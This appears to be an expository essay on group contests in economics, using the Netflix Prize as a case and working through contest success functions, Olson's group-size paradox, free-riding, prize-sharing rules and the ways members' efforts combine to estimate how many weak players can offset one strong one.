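# Group contests: can a coalition of weaker players offset one strong contestant?

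## Contests and the arithmetic of numbers against strength

Contest theory is a branch of economics about rivals who spend money, time or other resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and who cannot recover what they spend whether they win or lose. Examples include elections, lawsuits, patent races, lobbying, sport and war. In a group contest, at least one side has several players who win or lose together. When one strong player faces several weaker ones who may combine, how many of them does it take to match the strong player, and what obstacles do they face?

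The Netflix Prize, which ran from October 2006 to July 2009, offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in the accuracy of Netflix's film recommendations. Netflix (2009) reported that more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries entered. The members of one team, BellKor, won every interim award. By June 2009 they had merged with two rival teams to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and passed the 10 percent mark, after which the rules gave everyone else thirty days to beat them. Copeland (2009), in *Box office boffo for brainiacs*, reports that nearly all the other leading teams joined forces against the leader during those thirty days, dozens of them under the name The Ensemble.

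The Ensemble almost won the Netflix Prize. KDnuggets (2009), a data-mining newsletter, reported that on the last day The Ensemble moved ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos drew level with less than half an hour to go, and The Ensemble submitted one more entry four minutes before the close. The two sides tied on the hidden ratings that decided the prize, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the money because its entry had arrived about twenty minutes earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* describes both finalists as alliances of teams that had to join forces to stay in the race, so this was not a pure case of the weak against the strong.

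### From effort to odds

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón defines a contest by five elements: the contenders, the efforts they can make, the prize, the cost of effort, and a rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. In the Netflix contest, the effort was mostly working time, which the losers could not recover. One Caltech graduate recalls in Engineering and Science's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010) that he spent most of a year doing research, alone and without a job, before he joined a team spanning eleven countries.

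Economists call the rule that yields the chances a contest success function, or CSF. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to the production function of ordinary economics, with two differences: what comes out is a probability and not a quantity of goods, and one side's input works against the other's. Write X for the effective effort of one side and Y for that of the other. The most common CSF, the ratio form that Gordon Tullock made standard in 1980, gives the first side a chance of

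p = X^r / (X^r + Y^r)

and the second side the remainder. If nobody spends anything, the odds are even.

Effective effort is effort multiplied by ability. An hour of work yields one unit of effective effort from a weak player and k units from a strong player with a capability ratio of k. Jia and colleagues instead multiply by ability after raising effort to the power r, so a weight of 25 in their formula corresponds to a capability ratio of 5 when r is 2.

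The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. At r = 1 the contest works like a lottery, so a side with two thirds of the total effective effort wins two times in three. As r grows, a small lead in effective effort increases a side's chance of winning by more, and in the limit the side with the lead always wins. Economists call that limit an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays and only the highest gets anything. As r falls towards zero, effort matters less and the outcome approaches a coin toss. The Netflix Prize was close to an all-pay auction, since one side received a million dollars and a rival with the same score received nothing.

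In practice, the exponent r depends on the kind of struggle. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) recounts an interpretation of r as a "technology parameter" of war, which associates conventional war with a CSF that favours the richer side and guerrilla war with one that favours the poorer.

One of the derivations of this formula that Jia and colleagues review suits a problem about numbers particularly well. Each side runs some independent trials, each trial yields an idea of random quality, and the side with the single best idea wins. The economists Baye and Hoppe proved that such an innovation tournament has the same structure as a contest with r = 1. For example, if one side runs ten trials and the other five, and the quality of every idea is drawn from the same distribution, each of the fifteen ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with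 probability 10/15. A strong player with k = 5 is then someone who completes five trials in the time a weak player needs for one. No finite k can represent a player who reaches ideas that no number of weak trials would ever produce.

The ratio form can also be derived from axioms. Corchón reports a result of Skaperdas that it is the only form that meets a short list of conditions. These include that more effort helps the player who makes it and hurts the rest, that counting effort in hours or minutes makes no difference, and that the relative odds of any two contenders stay the same when a third drops out. Corchón doubts the last condition, and constructs a three-team football league in which one team's departure changes which of the other two is likely to come first. His objection does not apply when there are only two sides, but it does apply to weak players who are still competing separately.

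### The full-pooling benchmark

Now let n weak players pool everything. Each spends one unit of effort, the efforts add, and nobody holds back; the strong player also spends one unit. Then X is n, Y is k, and the group wins with probability

p = n^r / (n^r + k^r).

For a group of ten the formula gives these chances:

| Decisiveness | Ten against k = 5 | Ten against k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 59% | 41% |
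| r = 1 (lottery) | 67% | 33% |
| r = 2 | 80% | 20% |
| r = 4 | 94% | 6% |
| very large r (all-pay auction) | near 100% | near 0% |

The columns mirror each other because ten is twice five and half of twenty.

The break-even number, the size at which the group has even odds, is k. Twenty weak players therefore match a strong player of capability ratio 20, at any value of r. The decisiveness of the contest, r, determines how much a surplus or shortfall of members changes the odds. To have a 90 percent chance against the same player, the group needs 180 members at r = 1, 60 at r = 2 and 35 at r = 4. A noisy contest, where r is low, thus gives a small group a better chance of a lucky win but requires a large group to add more members to be safe.

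Decisiveness also changes how much each new member adds. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that the ratio form gives increasing returns at first when the exponent exceeds 1. At r = 2 and k = 20, a single weak player has about a 0.25% chance of winning. The twelfth to join adds more than three percentage points, and the gains shrink after that. At r = 1, the first player adds the most, nearly five points, and each later one adds less. In a decisive contest, the early members of an alliance therefore gain almost nothing from joining unless others follow.

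Two assumptions in the benchmark are questionable. The first is that the strong player exerts the same effort as any one opponent. If the strong player exerts twice as much, the break-even number doubles. The second is that only the ratio of the two sides' efforts matters. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative CSF in which the difference matters. Under the ratio form at r = 1, a group with 100 units of effort against 50 has the same 67 percent chance of winning as one with ten against five. Hirshleifer's difference form, calibrated to give 67 percent for ten against five, gives 99.9 percent for 100 against 50.

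Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited roughly an idealised battlefield, with full information and weapons whose performance never declines. He thought the difference form was better where the losing side has refuges and the winner gets tired or distracted. Corchón's practical objection to difference forms is that the odds depend on whether one measures spending in dollars or cents. Both forms give even odds when effective effort is equal, so the break-even number of weaker players is the same under either, but the odds above and below that number differ.

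### How a real group falls short

A group of n people seldom produces n units of effective effort. Members may hold back, their efforts may combine to less than their sum, and some may never join or may leave.

Holding back is the problem economists have studied most. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) treats the incentive to free-ride, or give less because other members' efforts will benefit you anyway, as the fundamental difference between group and individual contests, with an effect that depends on the group's size, how members' investments combine and what they know. If ten members compete against k = 5 at r = 1 and one of them does nothing, the group's chance of winning falls only from 66.7 to 64.3 percent, while the idle member saves a full unit of effort.

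Whether a member gains by staying idle depends on the prize. Every member of the winning group enjoys a public prize in full, such as the repeal of a law they all dislike, while a private prize must be divided among them. If the prize in the example is public and worth $1 million to each member, the idler gives up about $24,000 in expected winnings. If it is $1 million in cash, split into ten equal shares, the idler gives up about $2,400 and will stay idle whenever a unit of effort costs more than that. The Netflix prize was private. Netflix let the winning team decide how to split the money, and according to Copeland, AT&T took a portion because two of the winners had worked on the problem on company time. A group can also pay its members in proportion to what they put in, which gives each member a reason to work.

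The balance between numbers and strength also depends on cost elasticity, written α, which measures how fast the marginal cost of effort rises with effort. When α is 0, cost is linear and the tenth hour of work costs as much as the first. When α is 1, cost is quadratic and doubling effort doubles the marginal cost. Rising marginal costs favour numbers, since ten people who work an hour each avoid the higher cost of one person's tenth hour. According to a textbook chapter, *Contests between Groups* (2024), whether Mancur Olson was right that small groups can outdo large ones depends on several factors, including the nature of the prize and the cost of effort.

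The group impact function is the rule that combines the members' efforts into one group effort. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, a review of the experimental literature, gives the sum as the most common choice, with the best member's effort or the worst member's as the alternatives. The benchmark uses the sum. The Netflix teams instead blended hundreds of algorithms, and Copeland reports that Chris Volinsky, BellKor's manager, thought the new partners were useful because they approached the problem from a different angle. Two teams with the same method would presumably have gained much less by merging.

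Finally, the weaker players have to form an alliance, which is hard because they are also one another's rivals. They must share the prize and may quarrel over it afterwards, and a member who expects the others to drop out has little reason to stay. Thousands of teams had nearly three years to combine against the front-runner, yet The Ensemble formed only in the last month, when the alternative was certain defeat.

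These losses multiply. Thirty weak players are one and a half times as many as it takes to match a strong player with k = 20. If they pooled everything, they would win 60 percent of the time at r = 1 and 69 percent at r = 2. If only twenty join and each gives half of what they could, the group's effective effort falls from thirty units to ten, and its chance of winning falls to 33 percent at r = 1 and 20 percent at r = 2.

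### What each kind of evidence can show

The size of these losses can be partly worked out mathematically. Given a prize, a cost function and a CSF, a theorist can calculate what each player will spend in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone. The answers are exact and show which assumption produces which result. They are less reliable as predictions about people. Sheremeta notes that the theory in economics and political science usually assumes pure self-interest, full rationality and correct beliefs about what others will do.

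Laboratory experiments test those assumptions. Sheremeta argues for using experiments because researchers outside the laboratory can observe only performance, which mixes effort with ability and luck. In a typical experiment, effort is money that a subject chooses to give up, so the experimenter can record it exactly, fix k and r in advance, and see who free-rides. But many of the groups in the studies he reviews have only three to six members, and a few subjects playing for modest sums may not behave like a large alliance with much to lose.

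Games of skill such as chess have wider gaps in ability, and ratings that measure them. They are good evidence on how well many weaker players combine their thinking, but poor evidence on free-riding, because the result of a game does not show how hard each member of a team tried.

Wars and animal fights have real stakes, and the parties choose both their allies and their fights. A coalition that expects to lose may never attack, so the battles that took place are not a fair sample of those that could have. Jia and colleagues list endogeneity among the difficulties of estimating a CSF from data, and this is an example of it, because the causes being studied depend on the parties' own choices.

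The conduct of AI agents and human institutions bears most directly on whether institutions acting together could match a much more capable AI. An observer can often see who joined a coalition, who shared information and who dropped out. The capability ratio, k, is harder to determine, and without it the observer cannot tell whether a coalition of a given size was large enough.

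## Theory: free-riding and the size of the group

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests" (quoted in Esteban and Ray, *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, 2001). Economists call this the group-size paradox, because it implies that a group can weaken itself by adding members. If Olson was right, a hundred weak players could do worse against a strong one than ten would.

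Olson argues that members of a larger group have less reason to work, because each loses less by being idle and, when the prize must be divided, each gets a smaller share.

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had earlier used a similar argument to explain why governments adopt protective tariffs. Suppose a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one person. Pareto expected that person to fight hard for it and the thousand to resist weakly, so the measure would probably pass.

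Esteban and Ray point out that rulers have long followed the maxim "divide and conquer", which would be bad advice if splitting an opponent into small groups made it more effective. They also note that lobbies tend to appeal to broad categories of people, even when they want money that would have to be shared among more claimants. Before their paper, most theorists had settled on the compromise that Olson is right about private prizes and wrong about public ones.

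### Public prizes and linear costs

*Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) was the first work devoted to contests between groups over a public prize, according to *Essays in Contest Theory* (Simeonov, 2020), a doctoral thesis that reviews this literature. In the paper's example, a local authority will clean up the air in one of two places, and the residents of each spend money to have theirs chosen. Everyone values clean air equally, costs are linear and r is 1. In equilibrium, the two places spend the same total and have the same chance of winning, however many people live in each. Together they spend half of what clean air is worth to a single resident.

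To see why, suppose clean air is worth $1,000 to each resident. Each will spend another dollar only if it raises the chance of winning by enough to be worth a dollar to him or her alone. In equilibrium, that stops being true once the town has spent $250, no matter who spent it. If a newcomer contributes $10, the others cut their contributions by $10. A town of ten thousand therefore spends the same $250 as a town of ten. Larger groups are neither more nor less likely to win, so the paradox does not hold in its strict form.

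Free-riding is more extreme when members value the prize differently. Baik and Lee (2025) show in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* that with linear costs, only the member who values the prize most contributes. Once the group has spent enough to satisfy that member, nobody else finds it worthwhile to spend more. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small, and economists have since looked for it in NATO's defence budgets.

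Under these assumptions, a group's strength depends only on the member with the most at stake. A larger group still has a small advantage if stakes vary, because it is more likely to include someone with a very large stake. If the member with the most at stake runs out of money, other members contribute too.

### What changes when effort gets harder

Esteban and Ray replaced the assumption of linear costs. In their model several groups compete, efforts within a group add up, and r is 1. The prize can be partly public and partly private. If P is the value of the public part to each member, M the total value of the private part, and λ the weight on the public part, then each member of a winning group of N people receives

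w = λP + (1 − λ)M/N.

Each member adds effort until the gain from a little more equals its marginal cost. With A for the total effort of all groups and p for the member's own group's chance of winning, that happens when

(1 − p)w/A = marginal cost of effort.

Esteban and Ray prove that the contest has exactly one equilibrium if marginal cost rises with effort and starts from zero. Linear cost is therefore a limiting case that their model excludes.

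A new member affects the group in two ways. The work falls on more people, so each can do less of it, at a lower marginal cost. The private part of the prize also falls into smaller pieces, which gives each member less reason to work. Esteban and Ray's condition for the group to gain on balance is

θ ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the cost elasticity (its lowest value, if it varies) and θ is the public part's share of what each member would receive, λP/w.

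Their first proposition is that, within one equilibrium, a larger group is more likely to win than a smaller one when the condition holds. Their second is that, under the same condition, a group becomes more likely to win as it grows, with the others adjusting their efforts. If α is above 1, larger groups win more often even when the prize is entirely private.

Suppose the public part is worth $100 to each member, the private part is a pot of $100,000, and α is 0.5. In a group of 100, each member's share of the pot is $1,000, so θ is only 9 percent and a new member lowers the group's chance of winning. In a group of 1,000, the share is $100, θ is 50 percent, and the condition is just met. Above that size, each new member raises the group's chance of winning, so Olson's paradox would apply to this group only while it had fewer than 1,000 members.

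Esteban and Ray argue that anyone who gives time faces rising costs, since a day has only 24 hours and each hour given up is worth more than the last. People who cannot borrow freely also face rising costs when they give money. The costs of a rich lobby that can borrow at a constant rate of interest are closer to linear. Esteban and Ray infer that battles over welfare benefits should involve large groups, and battles over tariffs or tax cuts small ones. This account of the pattern is plausible, but they do not estimate α for any actual group.

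The advantage can also arise without rising costs. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, show that the same equations describe a group with linear costs in which a given total effort has more impact when more people supply it. For example, a hundred thousand people demonstrating for one hour may affect politicians differently from ten thousand demonstrating for ten hours.

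### The break-even number when members free-ride

Esteban and Ray's groups differ in size but not in ability. To apply their set-up to a strong player, let one side be a single person whose effort counts k times as much as a weak player's, and let the other side have n weak players. Everyone values a public prize at V and has the same cost function.

Each weak player exerts effort a and the strong player exerts x, so the group's effective effort is X = na and the strong player's is Y = kx. At r = 1 the group wins with probability X/(X + Y). A weak player who adds a little effort raises that probability at the rate Y/(X + Y)², and stops when

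V·Y/(X + Y)² = the weak player's marginal cost.

The strong player's extra effort counts k times, so the strong player stops when

V·kX/(X + Y)² = the strong player's marginal cost.

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

Y/X = k × (weak player's marginal cost ÷ strong player's marginal cost).

The number of weak players does not appear in this equation. Weak players can offset k only if each finds their last hour of work less burdensome than the strong player finds theirs. More members help because each can stop earlier, while the work is still easy.

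If the cost elasticity is constant, marginal cost is proportional to effort raised to the power α, and the ratio of marginal costs is (a/x)^α. Since Y/X is also kx/(na), the two expressions together give (x/a)^(1+α) = n. The strong player therefore works n^(1/(1+α)) times as hard as each weak one, and

Y/X = k / n^(α/(1+α)).

When k = 10 and n = 100, linear costs (α = 0) give a ratio of 10, and the group wins 9 percent of the time, the same as one weak player would alone. With quadratic costs (α = 1), the ratio is 10/√100 = 1, so the odds are even. Each weak player then works a tenth as hard as the strong player, so the hundred together supply ten times the strong player's raw effort, just enough to offset k.

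If the prize is private, has the same total value and is split equally, each weak player competes for V/n. The same steps lead to

Y/X = k·n^((1−α)/(1+α)).

With linear costs, the ratio is now 1,000 and the group wins 0.1 percent of the time. With quadratic costs, the smaller shares exactly cancel the advantage of having more members, and the group again wins 9 percent of the time.

If the weak players instead coordinated fully over a public prize, each would count the benefit to all n members when choosing effort. Every weak player would then work as hard as the strong player, the ratio would be k/n, and the group would win 91 percent of the time. In this full-pooling benchmark, the break-even number is k.

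For a free-riding group, the break-even number with a public prize is k^((1+α)/α). With a private prize it is k^((α+1)/(α−1)) if α is above 1, and no number is enough otherwise. Rounded up to whole people:

| Cost elasticity | Public, k = 10 | Public, k = 20 | Private, k = 10 | Private, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | none | none | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 8,000 | none | none |
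| 1 (quadratic) | 100 | 400 | none | none |
| 2 | 32 | 90 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 18 | 43 | 47 | 148 |
| very large | about 10 | about 20 | about 10 | about 20 |

When costs rise very steeply, everyone works about equally hard whatever the incentives, and free-riding almost disappears. At the moderate elasticities in the middle of the table, doubling the strong player's ability much more than doubles the number of opponents needed. With a public prize and quadratic costs, that number quadruples.

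Pareto's example fits the private-prize formula with k = 1 and n = 1,000, because the one beneficiary stands to gain a thousand times what each opponent stands to lose. His conclusion depends on the cost function, which he did not specify. The thousand opponents win 0.1 percent of the time if costs are linear, much as he expected, but half the time if costs are quadratic.

The favourable results also assume that the marginal cost of effort starts at zero. In a very large group each member does very little, so the marginal cost of the first bit of effort matters most. If a member has to read up on the issue or travel to a meeting, marginal cost may never fall below a certain floor. The equation for Y/X then implies that weak players, however many there are, can reach even odds over a public prize only if that floor is below 1/k of the strong player's marginal cost. If k = 10, for example,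 the marginal cost of a weak player's first hour must be less than a tenth of that of the strong player's last hour.

### More decisive contests

Raising r increases the marginal gain from effort by the same factor on both sides. The strong player's lead in effective effort, Y/X, therefore stays the same, but the contest rewards it more. The group's chance of winning becomes 1/(1 + (Y/X)^r). For k = 10 and n = 100 the results are:

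| Prize and costs | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, linear | 24% | 9% | no such equilibrium |
| Public, quadratic | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Private, linear | 3% | 0.1% | no such equilibrium |
| Private, quadratic | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| Public, quadratic, coordinated | 76% | 91% | 99% |

As in the full-pooling benchmark, the break-even number does not depend on r, so long as the equilibrium exists.

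The equilibrium exists whenever r is no greater than 1 + α. A player's marginal gain from effort then falls steadily relative to its marginal cost as effort increases, so the player does best where the two are equal. The equilibrium is therefore guaranteed for r up to 2 with quadratic costs and up to 1 with linear costs, although with linear costs it can also exist slightly above 1.

At r = 2 with linear costs and a public prize, the formula would give the group a 1 percent chance of winning. A member who supplied all of the group's effort would have to spend nearly twice what that chance was worth, and would do better to spend nothing. But if the group spent nothing, the strong player could cut effort almost to zero, and a weak player would then gain by spending again. No fixed set of efforts is stable, so in equilibrium players have to randomise.

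### Paying members for effort

If members split a private prize equally, an idle member receives as much as a hard-working one. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, studied how groups' rules for dividing the prize affect what they spend. In the notation of Nitzan and Ueda, in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, a member who exerts effort a in a group of n with total effort X receives the fraction

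δ·a/X + (1 − δ)/n

of the prize. At δ = 0 everyone receives the same, and at δ = 1 shares are proportional to effort. Simeonov reports that under equal division Nitzan found what Olson had predicted: larger groups spend less and win less often. When shares are proportional to effort, a group's spending rises in proportion to its size and larger groups win more often.

Nitzan's groups consist of equally able people, and the rule makes less difference against a strong player. If a hundred weak players facing k = 10 at r = 1 divide a private prize in proportion to effort, their chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 10 percent with linear costs and from 9 to 62 percent with quadratic costs. With linear costs, adding more weak players barely raises their chance above 10 percent. The rule increases their effort but doesn't reduce their cost of effort relative to the strong player's.

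Competition for shares can also make members work too hard for their own good. Nitzan and Ueda let each group choose δ, the fraction of the prize divided by effort, to maximise its members' payoffs without knowing the other groups' rules. For a purely private prize that members value in proportion to its size, their solution sets δ equal to the group's chance of losing. The hundred weak players with quadratic costs would have an even chance of winning, and would divide half the prize by effort and half equally. If they put more weight on effort, their chance of winning would not rise enough to make up for the extra work.

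Nitzan and Ueda conclude that when groups choose their own rules, a larger group wins more often unless the prize is purely private. This result is stronger than Esteban and Ray's because it does not depend on how fast costs rise, but it does depend on the assumption that rivals cannot observe the rule. In *Strategic choice of sharing rules in collective contests*, two groups compete for a mixed prize, and the large group usually uses its rule to drive the small one out of the contest. When the prize is private enough, however, the small group wins more often and the paradox returns.

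In a model that Simeonov attributes to Baik and S. Lee (1997), two groups compete for a private prize, and either group may collect equal payments from its members and return the money in proportion to effort. The smaller group does this and is more likely to win, so stronger incentives can make up for a group's small size.

Olson saw selective incentives, rewards that only contributors receive, as a remedy for free-riding. They are hard to use in practice because someone has to observe who did what. Simeonov notes that firms often pay bonuses for team performance because they cannot observe individual performance or prove it in court. A group cannot use a public prize as a selective incentive, since by definition idle members enjoy it in full.

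A group that cannot observe effort can still choose whom to reward. Simeonov describes Nitzan and Ueda's 2014 result that unequal stakes can improve a group's performance against a very strong opponent, and that with linear costs the best arrangement gives the whole private prize to one member. In the worked example this raises the group's chance from 0.1 to 9 percent because one person now has a reason to fight, but it also reduces the alliance to one weak player fighting alone. With quadratic costs the arrangement has no advantage over equal shares, and with steeper costs it is worse.

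### Winning more often without being better off

Esteban and Ray's third proposition is that members of larger groups have higher payoffs if the prize is purely public. If it is purely private, their payoffs are lower, even when the larger group is more likely to win.

Suppose a group of 10 and a group of 80 compete for $1.2 million in cash, which the winners split equally. Everyone is equally able, and α is 2. The larger group wins two times in three, but each member's share of the prize is only $15,000, so the expected payoff is about $10,000 after subtracting the small cost of effort. The smaller group wins one time in three, but each member's share is $120,000, so the expected payoff is about $39,000. People who chose their side by expected payoff would prefer the small group, and its members would have good reason to turn newcomers away.

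Greater effort can also leave members worse off. Kolmar and Wagener (2010), in *Inefficient Group Organization as Optimal Adaption to Dominant Environments*, find that a relatively weak group may do best not to suppress its own free-riding, even when it could do so at no cost. In an extreme version of the worked example, two weak players with linear costs face k = 10 over a public prize worth $1 million to each player. If they free-ride, they win 9 percent of the time, and their expected gain net of effort averages about $50,000 each. If they coordinate, they win 17 percent of the time, but the strong player responds by working two thirds harder, and each weak player's expected net gain falls to about $28,000. With four or more weak players, coordination leaves them better off.

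### How much of Olson's claim survives

In Esteban and Ray's model, individual members contribute less in larger groups, whatever the cost elasticity and the mix of public and private prizes. Olson wrote that a larger group also falls further short of the best it could do, and this also happens in the worked example. With a public prize, free-riding multiplies the strong player's lead by n^(1/(1+α)) compared with full coordination, and this factor grows with the size of the group, n. For a hundred members, it is 100 with linear costs and 10 with quadratic costs.

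But a growing group can fall further short of its potential and still become stronger, because its potential grows too. Olson's conclusion that larger groups achieve less follows only when the prize is private enough and costs are close enough to linear. In Esteban and Ray's model with a constant α, it holds for groups of every size only if the prize is purely private and α is below 1. If any part of the prize is public, groups above a certain size gain from every recruit. Their reply therefore refutes the paradox as a general law, but weak players facing a strong one may still need k² or k³ members even when every recruit helps.

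In all of these models, every member wants the group to win. Baik and Lee drop that assumption. In their example, regions compete to host an airport that would bring jobs to some residents and noise to others. Each resident can spend money to help the region's bid or to sabotage it, and sabotage subtracts from the region's effective effort. Costs are linear.

The outcome depends on the most enthusiastic and the most hostile resident of each region. Suppose the most enthusiastic resident in each region would gain $1 million, and a dollar of sabotage cancels a dollar of support. If nobody would lose more than $500,000 from the airport, no one sabotages and only the most enthusiastic resident of each region contributes. If the most hostile resident of each region would lose at least $2 million, only those two residents spend anything, all of it on sabotage, and the regions compete not to get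 the airport. Opponents free-ride on one another, as supporters do.

If a single strong player with k = 10 replaces one of the regions, sabotage becomes less tempting because the group will probably lose anyway. A hostile member would now have to stand to lose about $909,000 to find sabotage worthwhile, up from $500,000. But the group spends only about $83,000 in total, and a member with that much to lose would find it worthwhile to cancel all of it. A larger alliance is more likely to contain such a member, and with linear costs and a public prize, its size does not offset this risk.

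## Theory: how members' efforts combine

The models of free-riding add members' efforts together, so one member's hour can replace another's. This makes sense when contributions are interchangeable, such as money for a legal fund. If costs are linear and the prize is public, only the member with the most at stake pays into the fund.

In many groups, unlike a legal fund, members specialise and so make one another more useful. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2010), in *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts*, give the examples of research projects, armed forces and sports teams. They quote the economists Alchian and Demsetz, who defined team production as work whose output is not a sum of separate outputs.

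### When only the best effort counts

In fourball golf, two partners each play their own ball and the team takes the better score. *Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) studies contests of this kind over a public prize. In every equilibrium, at most one member of each group makes any effort. If two members were working, the one doing less could stop without changing the group's result.

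The member who values the prize most can be one of the free-riders. There is always an equilibrium in which the keenest member of each active group does the work. But if a less keen member is already working, the keenest cannot add to that effort and can only help by exceeding it alone. Suppose the working member values the prize at $1 million, costs are linear, r is 1 and the two sides have even odds. A colleague who values the prize at up to about $2.9 million will prefer to do nothing. If the group instead faces a strong player with k = 10 and a stake of $1 million, the limit falls to about $1.7 million, because free-riding is less attractive when the working member will probably lose.

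A member who does all the group's work would do just as well alone, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the most capable players may join such coalitions for the chance to free-ride on someone less keen.

*The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information* (Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan, 2013) models a fully decisive contest, in which the group with the best single effort always wins. Its example is the amicus curiae brief, in which an outsider to an American court case offers arguments for one side. A brief that repeats someone else's argument adds very little. Yet the Supreme Court received more than 150 such briefs in the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act, so a model with one active member per side leaves out other members who also contribute.

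In their model, several members of a group can be active if each chooses effort at random. Suppose two groups of equal size compete for a prize worth $1 million to each member. With one active member in each group, a group's best effort averages $500,000, and the active members gain nothing after costs. With five active members in each group who cannot coordinate, free-riding on both sides lowers the average best effort to about $198,000, and each active member gains about $444,000 after costs.

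Free riding does more harm to a group when its rival doesn't have the same problem. In the equilibria that Barbieri and colleagues examine for groups of unequal size, the larger group is less likely to win, other things equal. Each of its members has more colleagues to rely on, which lowers the highest effort any of them makes. Olson's paradox therefore reappears even though the prize is public.

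Part of the loss comes from members not knowing who should act. In *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, the group with the best effort wins, and people decide whether to join their group knowing only their own stake. The paper compares three rules for what those who join learn before they invest: nothing, the stakes of their own group's members, or everyone's stakes.

Suppose there are two groups of two, joining is free, and each person's stake is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. The two groups' best efforts then add up, on average, to:

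| What members learn | Total of the two best efforts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $333,000 |
| Stakes within their own group | $533,000 |
| Everyone's stakes | $467,000 |

Members who learn nothing hold back, because a colleague may outdo them and waste their effort. Once they know one another's stakes, the member with the most at stake can make the effort and the others can make none. The paper assumes that groups settle on this arrangement, although other equilibria exist. Learning about the rival group instead reduces effort in this example, because the weaker of the two members competing for their groups now knows they are outmatched and sometimes gives up. In a contest between two individuals, who have no colleagues to coordinate with, full disclosure lowers total effort from $333,000 to $278,000.

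When joining is costly, full disclosure also attracts more members. Under the other two rules, someone with a low stake wins only if a colleague has the highest stake in the contest. Under full disclosure, a colleague with the second-highest stake may also win, so joining is worth more. Both groups in this model are equally well informed, so the rules change how much they spend but not their odds of winning. A strong player acting alone has nobody to coordinate with, however, so only the alliance is weakened when its members don't know one another's stakes.

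In all of these models, performance depends on effort alone. If every weak player supplies one unit of effort, the group's best effort is one unit however many members it has, and it can never match a strong player with k above 1. In Baye and Hoppe's innovation tournaments, where results also depend on luck, ten weak players who run one trial each match a strong player who runs ten. Even when only its best result counts, a group gains more from numbers when its members' results vary more for reasons other than effort.

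### When the worst effort counts

Suppose each household along a river maintains a stretch of the embankment, and the water comes over at the lowest point. Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, shows that when efforts combine this way, the member of each group who values the prize least plays the decisive role.

Nobody can free-ride in such a group, because a member who does less lowers the effort of the whole group, but the members still have to coordinate. No household gains by building higher than its neighbours, so any common height up to the one the least interested household would choose is stable, including no embankment. Lee shows that only one of these equilibria is coalition-proof, meaning that no set of players could gain by leaving it under an agreement they would then keep.

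Even the best of these outcomes gives a group of weak players little. With linear costs and a public prize, identical members each exert no more effort than they would if competing alone, so against k = 10 they win 9 percent of the time, the same as if their efforts added up. But because every member must exert that much effort, a group of a hundred exerts a hundred times as much in total as it would if efforts added up.

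Free-riding is therefore a poor guide to a group's strength. Lee and Song (2014), in *Optimal Group Contest*, find that it can even help the organiser of a contest. If the organiser gives more weight to the ablest members' performance, the weaker members free-ride on them, and the ablest work harder.

A group can also get stuck at a low level of effort when the side with the higher effort is certain to win. In an all-pay auction between two individuals, no fixed pair of bids is stable, because either player could win by bidding slightly more. Chowdhury, Lee and Topolyan (2016), in *The Max‐Min Group Contest*, study groups whose effort is set by their lowest individual effort. They find equilibria in which all active players make the same effort and nobody randomises. A tie at a modest level can last because no member can raise the group's lowest effort alone.

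### A formula for the cases in between

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel use a single formula that includes the sum and comes as close as one likes to the worst effort. If member i supplies effort xᵢ, the group's effective effort is

X = (x₁^γ + x₂^γ + … + xₙ^γ)^(1/γ).

Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES. At γ = 1 it is the sum of members' efforts. As γ falls, members become harder to replace, and as γ goes to minus infinity only the lowest effort counts. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel stop at γ = 1, but the formula also works above it, where members' efforts overlap. As γ goes to infinity, it approaches the highest effort.

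Suppose two members supply 20 hours between them. At γ = 0.5, a split of 16 and 4 hours produces 36 units of effective effort and an even split produces 40. At γ = 2, the uneven split produces 16.5 units and the even split 14.1. A group therefore gets more from the same total hours by spreading the work when γ is below 1 and by concentrating it when γ is above 1. With γ above 1 and linear costs, there is again an equilibrium in which one member does all the work.

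If all n weak players supply one unit each, as in the full-pooling benchmark, the formula gives X = n^(1/γ) for any γ above 0. The group's chance of winning becomes

p = n^(r/γ) / (n^(r/γ) + k^r),

and the break-even number is k^γ. The chances below are for r = 1, and the break-even numbers hold for any r.

| How efforts combine | Ten against k = 20 | Break-even, k = 20 | Break-even, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
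| γ = 0.5 | 83% | 5 | 10 |
| γ = 1 (sum) | 33% | 20 | 100 |
| γ = 2 | 14% | 400 | 10,000 |
| Best effort only | 5% | none | none |
| Worst effort only | 5% | none | none |

The exponent has an even larger effect on how many members a group needs to be very likely to win. For a 90 percent chance against a contestant with k = 100 at r = 1, the group needs 30 members at γ = 0.5, 900 at γ = 1 and 810,000 at γ = 2.

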